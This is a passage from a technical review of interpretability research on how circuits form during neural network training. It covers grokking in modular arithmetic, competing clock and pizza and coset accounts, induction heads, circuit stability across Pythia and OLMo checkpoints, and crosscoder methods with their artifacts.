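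Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could only adjust how strongly each table counted. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

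The new predictions come from the size of the training set. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general algorithm. To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and trained them further on a small part of the same data. If the part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, the drop was sharp as the training set shrank, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The network already got every remaining example right, so it is hard to see why it would get worse unless memorising now needed smaller weights.

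The researchers also looked for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of them. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy after a late improvement. This is weaker support for their theory, which they say does not strictly imply semi-grokking because the network could also end up with only one of the circuits. Failing to find semi-grokking would therefore not have counted against the theory.

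They admit that their theory does not explain why other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and they suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own. The theory also fits a little awkwardly with an earlier result from Nanda and colleagues, whose networks for adding modulo 53 never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. According to the theory, the strength of weight decay should not affect which circuit the network ends up using. It can affect how quickly the network generalises, though, so the networks with weaker weight decay may just have needed more training.

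Ungrokking is better evidence than a curve fitted to an earlier training run because the researchers predicted it before they saw it. But it confirms only that the network contains some efficient circuit that generalises, since any other equally efficient algorithm would give the same result.

### Clock or pizza

Other algorithms do exist. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two that both place numbers on circles. The clock algorithm is the one described above. The pizza algorithm averages the points for $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. Their midpoint is

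$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only needs to work out which line it is, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a topping is on. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. The pizza's weak spot is pairs on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints fall near the centre, where all the lines meet. Circles at other frequencies help with those pairs.

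For one frequency, the logits of the two algorithms are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The restricted loss does not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. It keeps only the waves in $a+b$, and the extra factor in the pizza formula averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, over all pairs. Restricting a pizza network's logits therefore leaves a clock network's logits, about a third smaller, so the restricted loss should fall as either circuit forms. The excluded loss should rise in both cases, because the deletion removes most of the signal that either algorithm provides. The curves in the previous sections rule out a random walk, but they would look much the same if the network had learned the other algorithm.

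Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock and pizza algorithms with tests on finished networks. In a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the logits with each algorithm's formula. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance. The clock formula explained 75%, which could look like decent support if nobody had thought of the pizza algorithm. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs, because the responses are the same under the pizza algorithm but generally differ under the clock. The similarity was 99% in this network and 33% in one with ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular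 embeddings.

These tests don't explain why the pizza network had six circles when three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy and the other three reached only 16.7% by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker three formed early to handle the difficult opposite pairs, then lost most of their role as weight decay pruned the network. Training checkpoints could test this conjecture. If it is right, removing the weaker three should lower accuracy more at early checkpoints than at the end of training.

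*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, just as $k=14$ left 17, 9 and 1 almost tied in the table above. Several frequencies together leave one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders from several divisions can identify a number. Clock networks show the same pattern. If the paper is right, the progress measures did track the right algorithm, but only at the more abstract level of description that the two versions share.

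### Matrices or cosets

A second dispute is harder to settle by changing the level of description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on addition to groups, sets of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to reorder five items. Given two reorderings $a$ and $b$, the network must output the single reordering $ab$ that has the same effect as doing both.

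A representation of a group assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores these matrices in its embeddings, multiplies them in its MLP layer, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is highest when $c = ab$. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. For commutative groups, where order does not matter, the basic representations are Fourier waves, as *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) explains.

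In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that detect simple properties of the combined reordering. The simplest is parity, which is whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Combining two reorderings gives an even one exactly when their parities match. A neuron can detect this by receiving +1 for an even first input and −1 for an odd one, with the signs reversed for the second input, so that the total is zero when the parities match. Other neurons detect properties such as whether the result puts item 1 in position 5. The reorderings that share such a property form a coset, and the 25 properties of this kind, one for each item and position, are enough to identify any reordering of five items.

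Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that if a network scores $c$ by counting the cosets that $c$ shares with $ab$, its scores will correlate with the trace formula. Neurons that respond to cosets also concentrate on particular representations, so they can look like parts of a matrix calculation. But the researchers found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies the matrices, except in the case of parity, where the "matrix" is a single number.

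Their best test was an intervention on the finished network. Its MLP neurons pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. According to the coset account, only whether a total is zero matters, so the network should do better if the neurons also pass on the size of negative totals. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. When the researchers replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, the average loss over 128 networks fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

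They also tracked the cosets through training. For each neuron, they summed the variance of its input within each coset and divided by the overall variance. For one neuron, this ratio fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000. The median across a network fell from about 1 to nearly 0 as the held-out loss approached its final low value.

The other side has similar evidence, which makes this less impressive as support for the coset account. Varma and colleagues report that Chughtai and colleagues also found their circuit growing smoothly during training. We should expect both results if the coset account is right, because neurons that settle on cosets will concentrate on representations at the same time. A training curve can favour one explanation over another only if it tracks a quantity for which they predict different results. Researchers can usually measure such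 a quantity in the finished network, and they got their answer that way in both disputes.

### An induction circuit in three numbers

Validating a circuit explanation is hard partly because nobody can list all the alternatives in advance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough that they can be listed. Its input is a series of items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model must output that item's label. It has two attention layers and no MLP layers, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. If each item is a vector of $D$ numbers, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D=64$.

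The researchers proved that, under three assumptions, training can reach only a tiny part of this space. They assume that all weights start at zero, each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the item, label or position vectors does not change how likely the data are. Every weight matrix then stays a combination of a few fixed patterns, and 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe the whole model whatever its size. All-zero weights have this form, and whenever the weights have it, the gradient does too, so every training step preserves it.

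When the researchers trained the model, only three of the 19 grew large, and the loss fell as they did:

- one makes each label attend to the item before it;
- one makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches;
- one copies that label to the output.

Together these are an induction circuit. When the researchers fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner. Those 16 numbers cover everything else that the model could have learned under these assumptions, so the circuit didn't need any of it in order to form. This is a stronger result than a curve for one mechanism.

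Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in the model with only these three numbers, the numbers always emerge in the same order and the time this takes grows with the square of the context length. Researchers can therefore predict before training starts that doubling a long context will make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

The result also fits an earlier idea from Nanda and colleagues about why circuits appear suddenly. On random sequences with a repeated stretch, a previous-token head and an induction head are each useless without the other, so training improves both only slowly at first. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, and progress speeds up.

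The proof does not cover ordinary transformers. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer transformer on the same kind of task, and its final weights had a similar simple structure, with some noise. But real language models have MLP layers, start from random weights and learn many tasks at once, so there is no comparable list of what else they might have learned.

### Hindsight and transfer

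Apart from ungrokking and the result on context length, most of the evidence in these studies was gathered after researchers understood the finished network. They then chose a quantity to match it and computed that quantity for earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say the same of nearly all claims that internal changes give early warning of a new ability, including claims based on the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution.

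Hindsight is less of a problem for checking a circuit explanation than for early warning. The explanation describes the finished network and was devised without the earlier checkpoints, so they can still provide evidence against it. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the restricted loss uses the frequencies that the final network relies on. It has to be low by the end of training, so only its earlier values are informative. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids choosing frequencies in this way by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. The curves look broadly similar. Someone could use this version on an unfinished run, but only because the algorithm is already known. Even then, the researchers say that they cannot predict when a network will grok.

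It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Grokking needs limited data, and when Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on 60% or more of the possible pairs, the networks generalised at once. They also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. The loss still fell in bumps as the model learned each digit, but training and test loss fell together because the model had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Much of language-model pretraining is probably closer to this, so it may have no cleanup phase.

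Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in larger models too. But their explanation of the sudden switch requires just two kinds of circuit, with nothing in between, and a language model combines many circuits that probably differ widely in both. Barez and colleagues add that pretraining differs from the usual grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that no study has yet shown that the quantitative findings carry over.

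## Whether the same circuit persists across checkpoints, seeds and model sizes

When researchers have no formula to trace back through a language model's training, they can repeat the same circuit analysis at many checkpoints and compare the results. They can also repeat it on other training runs and larger models to see whether the same circuit appears there. If the circuit changes during training, someone who looks for the final model's circuit at an earlier checkpoint may examine the wrong heads.

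### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every saved checkpoint. They chose four simple tasks that earlier researchers had studied in other models:

- indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must give the name that has appeared only once;
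- greater-than, in which it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
- gendered pronouns, in which it should refer back to Paul as "he";
- subject-verb agreement, in which "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are".

Each prompt has a corrupted version, such as "The key on the cabinet", that pushes the model towards a different answer. The most accurate way to find a circuit is to patch connections one at a time with their values from the corrupted prompt and see how much the answer changes. That takes too many runs to repeat at every checkpoint, so the researchers used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates a connection's effect by taking the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts and multiplying it by how steeply performance changes with the receiving component's input,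 averaged over several points between the prompts. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

All the models except the smallest ended up performing about equally well on the tasks, and most of them learned each task after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. This fits the timing prediction, but Pythia has only about four checkpoints in that range, and some of the agreement between sizes could be due to the models training on the same text.

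The heads did not keep their roles, though performance hardly changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that behaviour late in training, just as another head gained it.

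To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model does IOI:

1. Induction heads detect that one of the names has occurred before. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name (the S stands for subject).
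3. Name-mover heads copy the other name. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

They then measured each step with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change to one component can affect the output only through chosen later components. For each step, they divided the effect of the heads with the expected role by the effect of all the heads that could influence that step. A ratio of 100% would mean that the heads with the expected role account for the whole effect. They reassigned roles at each checkpoint, so a new head could take over from an old one without lowering the ratio.

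Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed roughly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were above 70% for the third step and generally above 50% for the others, and they did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the algorithm stayed the same while the heads implementing it changed, because the ratios would have dropped if the new heads had worked differently.

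This evidence has some gaps. At a ratio of 50%, unclassified heads account for half of the effect. The test for the first step is lenient, since a head qualifies with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. The measurements begin only once every type of head is present, so they would miss a different method that the model used earlier. The researchers tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI, and they say that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, might give different results.

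Knowing that a model has a certain type of head is not enough to know what the head contributes. On IOI, copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2's performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, but they help Pythia's by lowering the probability of the wrong name.

### How much of the circuit survives

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either:

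$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two versions of a circuit is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. This number alone does not show whether the circuit has replaced its parts or only grown. Suppose a circuit has five heads when it forms, then loses three and gains a new one by the end of training. Two heads belong to both versions and six belong to at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A circuit that starts with one head and gains two more without losing any has the same overlap, 1/3.

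Tigges and colleagues computed this overlap for the attention heads and MLP layers in their circuits. Circuits were more stable in larger models, though the circuit for gendered pronouns could still change substantially late in training. Circuits gradually became more like the final one, but with many fluctuations. Some of these fluctuations may come from the search method, since a single checkpoint can contain several good circuits that share few connections. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, apparently because more heads shared each role in larger models.

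*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applies the same comparison to induction heads in up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Each test sequence contains a random pair of tokens A B, then filler, then A again. A head counts as an induction head if, at the second A, it attends to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

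All three models had such heads early in training, but the first set of heads had an overlap with the final set of only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. In OLMo no head dropped out. One of the three heads in its final circuit was there from the start, and the other two joined later. Pythia and OLMoE did lose strong heads. In OLMoE, the two heads that scored highest at formation fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

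Noise in the measurements is unlikely to explain this. Xu used the same method to track attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Dozens or hundreds of heads became sinks in each model, and none stopped being sinks, whereas a noisy method should have shown some stopping.

### Whether the lost heads still matter

A head can lose its attention pattern and still contribute to the behaviour, so Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia, setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points at formation but made almost no difference in the finished model, where they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that had dropped out still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end of training. One of these heads had become a sink and no longer mattered, but the two strongest had become duplicate-token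 heads, and ablating one of those two alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable and only the heads change, but the accuracy figures make this less certain. The finished models get only about 4–5% of the test sequences right, whereas accuracy must have been above 10% at formation, because ablations then removed 10 percentage points. The models therefore lost more than half of their accuracy on this test while the heads were changing. They may still copy well in ordinary text, but part of the turnover could reflect less use of induction on random tokens. The low final accuracy also makes the late ablations noisy, so Xu compares each one with several ablations of random heads from the same layers.

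The duplicate-token heads raise the question of whether OLMoE's induction algorithm changed during training, as well as the heads that carry it out. Xu treats finding the earlier copy of A as one step of induction, but the standard circuit has no separate head for this. A duplicate-token head would fit better in the second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention, where one head finds the position of the earlier copy and another attends to the position after it. OLMoE may have moved towards that algorithm. But a third OLMoE head was a duplicate-token head throughout training, and ablating it in the finished model lowered its score by 3.2 points, so the model may have used both methods all along.

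Xu's results suggest that researchers testing when a circuit forms should screen every head at every checkpoint, rather than track only the finished model's induction heads. In OLMoE, tracking only those heads would leave out the two strongest heads at formation, so copying could appear to start before the heads responsible for it. A critic might wrongly count this against the circuit explanation. Early checkpoints are more useful for finding the final induction heads. Two-thirds of them had already passed the screen after 0.3–2% of training, though so had other heads that later dropped out. Xu had one training run per model and expects the particular heads that leave or join to differ in another run.

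### Different random seeds

Comparing runs with different random seeds is harder than comparing checkpoints of one run. The order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. The third head in one run therefore need not correspond to the third head in another, so researchers have to match heads by what they do.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by their attention patterns. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each variant with two, four or eight layers and five for each 12-layer variant. The stability of head $i$ is

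$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is a set of prompts, $A_i(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, and $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is the table for head $j$ of the same layer in another run $n$. The formula finds the most similar head in each of the other runs and averages the similarities. A score of 1 means that every run has a head with the same attention pattern.

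In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models were generally least stable in their middle layers, and allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Training with the AdamW optimiser, which handles weight decay differently from standard Adam, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely affected how well the models predicted text. The similarity between two runs therefore depends partly on training choices that a circuit study may not report.

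The stability scores are hard to interpret. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is identical in every model, and that row is a larger share of the matrix when the prompt is short. This probably explains some of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found when they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours, which makes a good match easier to find there. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, but they show only that attention patterns differ, and two runs could divide the same algorithm differently between their heads.

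Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads become more important in later layers, though the correlations are small and noisy. If the pattern holds, the most important heads would be the hardest to find again in another run. The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were, but it was scored with a different measure, which ignores rotations of the whole space, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, models with different heads could plausibly pass on much the same information.

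Xu mentions six runs of a 51-million-parameter model in which different heads came to implement the same ability, much as the modular addition networks used the same algorithm with different frequencies. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained several sizes of Pythia with nine seeds each, but Bali and colleagues note that the study mainly compares task performance and the linguistic information that simple classifiers can extract from the models' activations. Similar results on those measures would not show that the circuits are similar.

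### When the model changes its strategy

In all these cases the model keeps doing roughly the same thing with different parts, but a model can also replace one strategy with another. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic data where the model could either copy the right label from the context or remember it from training. The models first learned to use the context, then gradually switched to memory while the training loss kept falling. A follow-up by Singh and other researchers, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), found that the final strategy was a hybrid in which the model recalls labels from its weights but still depends on the right label being in the context. This hybrid strategy develops more slowly than in-context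 learning but shares parts of its circuit, so it helps in-context learning emerge before replacing it.

A researcher who saw only the finished models in these experiments would have no reason to suspect that they once relied on in-context learning. The loss curve would not show the change in strategy either, because both strategies give correct answers on the training data. Detecting it requires a test on which the two strategies give different answers. Language models may change in similar ways, since some induction heads later become function-vector heads. However, pretraining text is far more varied than this synthetic data, and copying from context stays useful throughout training.

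Later training with a new objective is a harsher test of whether a circuit persists. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter language models that other researchers had retrained as diffusion models. These fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. For each task, they compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining, using only prompts that both versions got right:

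| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 to Dream | Overlap, LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Greater-than | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Filling in a missing passage | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the models largely keep their old circuits for the first two tasks, where the text before the answer is enough, and reorganise for the last two, where the answer depends on the whole sequence. The overlaps support this only loosely. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the overlap is higher for filling in a passage than for IOI. Even the highest overlap, 0.29, means that only about 450 of the 1,000 connections stayed the same. The positions of the important connections in the network are clearer evidence. On the last two tasks, their average layer dropped from between 13 and 17 to about 4 or 5. On greater-than it moved about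 four to six layers earlier, and on IOI it moved slightly later.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Attention heads are convenient to track because their number stays fixed during training, but one head can do several jobs. Many researchers therefore study features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint learn different dictionaries, and there is no simple way to match their entries.

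A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Let $a^c(x)$ be the activation of checkpoint $c$ on a token $x$. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from all the checkpoints and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, a^c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^c_i + b^c$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero, the $W^c_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights, and $b$ and $b^c$ are learned constants. The vector $d^c_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. In its basic form, training minimises

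$$\sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d^c_i\rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its vector for that checkpoint, $d^c_i$, towards zero. The length of this vector, called the decoder norm, therefore estimates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

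In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features either existed before training or began to form around step 1,000. Previous-token features, which respond to the token before the current one, appeared around steps 1,000–5,000 in the larger model. Induction features, which respond to the second A in a sequence such as A B … A and help the model predict B, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

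The order is what we would expect from the induction circuit, but the features and the heads form at different times. Induction heads form in Pythia after a few thousand steps, or a few billion tokens, whereas step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens. Most of these features are probably later products of the circuit rather than parts it needed in order to form. Tracking heads and tracking features can therefore give quite different dates for what sounds like the same mechanism.

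### Measuring what a feature does

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not that the model uses it. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's effect on three tasks (subject-verb agreement, induction and IOI). Where a task has a corrupted prompt $\tilde x$, the estimate starts from

$$\big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $m$ is performance on the task. This is the change in the feature between the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply performance depends on it. They checked the estimates by ablating the highest-scoring features, and also by ablating all the others. A few tens of features were enough to disrupt a task or restore it at checkpoints throughout training.

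For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first in training. Features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb formed later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. One of the three detects the end of the phrase more accurately than another with the same function. As with attention heads, the features involved changed while the model continued to do the task.

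Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared features by their effects directly. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb changes when the feature is set to zero. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

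$$\mathrm{RelIE}^c_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^c_i|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i|}$$

In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that denote people mattered most at the middle checkpoint, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints, although performance had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. Early features often responded to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some that began in one language.

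The shares don't show the size of an effect, so a feature that barely matters anywhere can still have a share of 1. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at features with large effects. The shares also don't show an effect's sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would have equal shares at both and look like a stable part of the mechanism.

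Bayazit and colleagues also tested how well RelIE and decoder norms predict the results of real ablations. For one agreement task in Pythia, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rank correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for decoder norms. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons, and decoder norms did slightly better in a few. The test somewhat favours RelIE because the researchers chose the features by their estimated effects. Even so, decoder norms alone are weak evidence that the model has started or stopped using a feature.

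### How crosscoders can mislead

The sparsity penalty can make a feature seem to appear suddenly. If a feature contributes an amount $s$ to the activations at some checkpoint, the crosscoder's estimate $g$ of that contribution minimises $(s-g)^2 + \lambda g$, so $g = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a true contribution of 0.3 at an early checkpoint is estimated as 0, and one of 1.0 at a late checkpoint is estimated as 0.7. The feature was present at both checkpoints but seems to belong only to the late one.

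Minder and colleagues described errors of this kind in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), where crosscoders wrongly attributed features to the fine-tuned model alone. Bayazit and colleagues use the penalty in the formula above, so the problem applies to their crosscoders. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that weighs less on strong features, which should reduce the problem.

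The opposite mistake is to treat two different things as one lasting feature. Ge and colleagues found that most features pointed in nearly perpendicular directions before and after step 1,000. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the early direction may be almost no help in predicting the later one. The crosscoder still records a single feature, because it allows a different direction at each checkpoint and only requires the feature strengths to be the same across checkpoints. It computes those strengths from the activations of every checkpoint, including later ones. A feature for plural subjects could therefore help reconstruct the activations of an early checkpoint that detects plural nouns but cannot yet identify which noun is the subject.

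Ge and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a single checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active, and the classifiers did better where the decoder norm was larger (the norm's average correlation with classifier error was −0.87). So the norm reflects how easily the feature can be read from that checkpoint. But a classifier can often read information that the model does not use.

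Ge and colleagues also discuss whether a crosscoder might merge unrelated features or split one feature in two. They argue that merged features would respond to a confusing mixture of inputs, and they saw no such mixtures. They did find occasional splits among very active features. If the two halves of a split feature are strongest at different checkpoints, it will look as though one concept has replaced another.

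Untrained networks are another source of false positives. Many of the features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, including most of those in the first two layers of the smaller model, exist at step 0, when the weights are still random. These features typically respond to one particular token. Even random weights turn different tokens into different activations, and a dictionary can pick these out. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning without the model having learned it. An account of how a feature formed needs the same analysis run on the untrained network as a control, which is easy to do.

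### How specific a stable claim can be

More detailed claims about a circuit are likely to hold for less of training. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the claim that head 6 of layer 4 is a name mover held for about 26 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The more general claim that name movers copy whichever name the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed held from the circuit's formation to the end of training, and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. To apply a circuit explanation to another checkpoint, seed or model size, researchers should therefore describe the roles and how they depend on each other, then search again for the heads that fill them.

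A claim can also stay true across training because it is too vague. "The model finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what came next" would hold whichever heads were involved, but it only restates the behaviour and fits both of the induction algorithms that Elhage and colleagues describe. A claim worth testing across training has to specify what information passes between the steps, so that a model could do the task and still contradict the claim. The path-patching ratios for IOI meet this standard because they would have fallen if unfamiliar heads had taken over. A similar test at each of Xu's checkpoints, applied to the link between previous-token heads and induction heads, could show whether OLMoE kept its original algorithm when its strongest induction heads became duplicate-token heads.

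## Experiments that change training to block or hasten a circuit

Most of the evidence so far comes from watching models train, where a circuit and a behaviour can develop together because something else causes both. Changing training so that the circuit forms earlier, later or not at all should show whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, if the change directly affects only the circuit.

Ablating a circuit after training tests a narrower claim than blocking it during training. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from the final model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also raise Saphra's objection that ablating a part can do damage unrelated to its function. An ablated model has no chance to adapt, but a model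 trained without the circuit can learn another method during the run. If the behaviour still fails to appear, the case that it depends on the circuit is much stronger.

If the behaviour appears without the circuit, the result is harder to interpret. The circuit was not necessary for the behaviour, but a model trained normally may still use it. Either result also depends on how else the change affected training.

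### Building part of the circuit into the architecture

Normally the induction circuit needs an earlier head to put information about the preceding token into the keys. Olsson and colleagues built that step into the model instead. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head $h$ mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde k^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

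Training sets $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The head has ordinary keys when this value is near 1, but when it is near 0, each position's key describes the previous token. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at position 3 would then describe B, so even in a single-layer model, a head could attend from the B at position 5 to position 3 and copy C.

Olsson and colleagues made predictions under two hypotheses. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition they normally miss, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiments, one-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than usual.

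The main rival explanation for the shared window is that the model is learning to use one layer's output in another. This cannot explain the gain in the one-layer model, which has no second attention layer. That gain must come from something a single attention layer can do with smeared keys, and induction is the obvious candidate.

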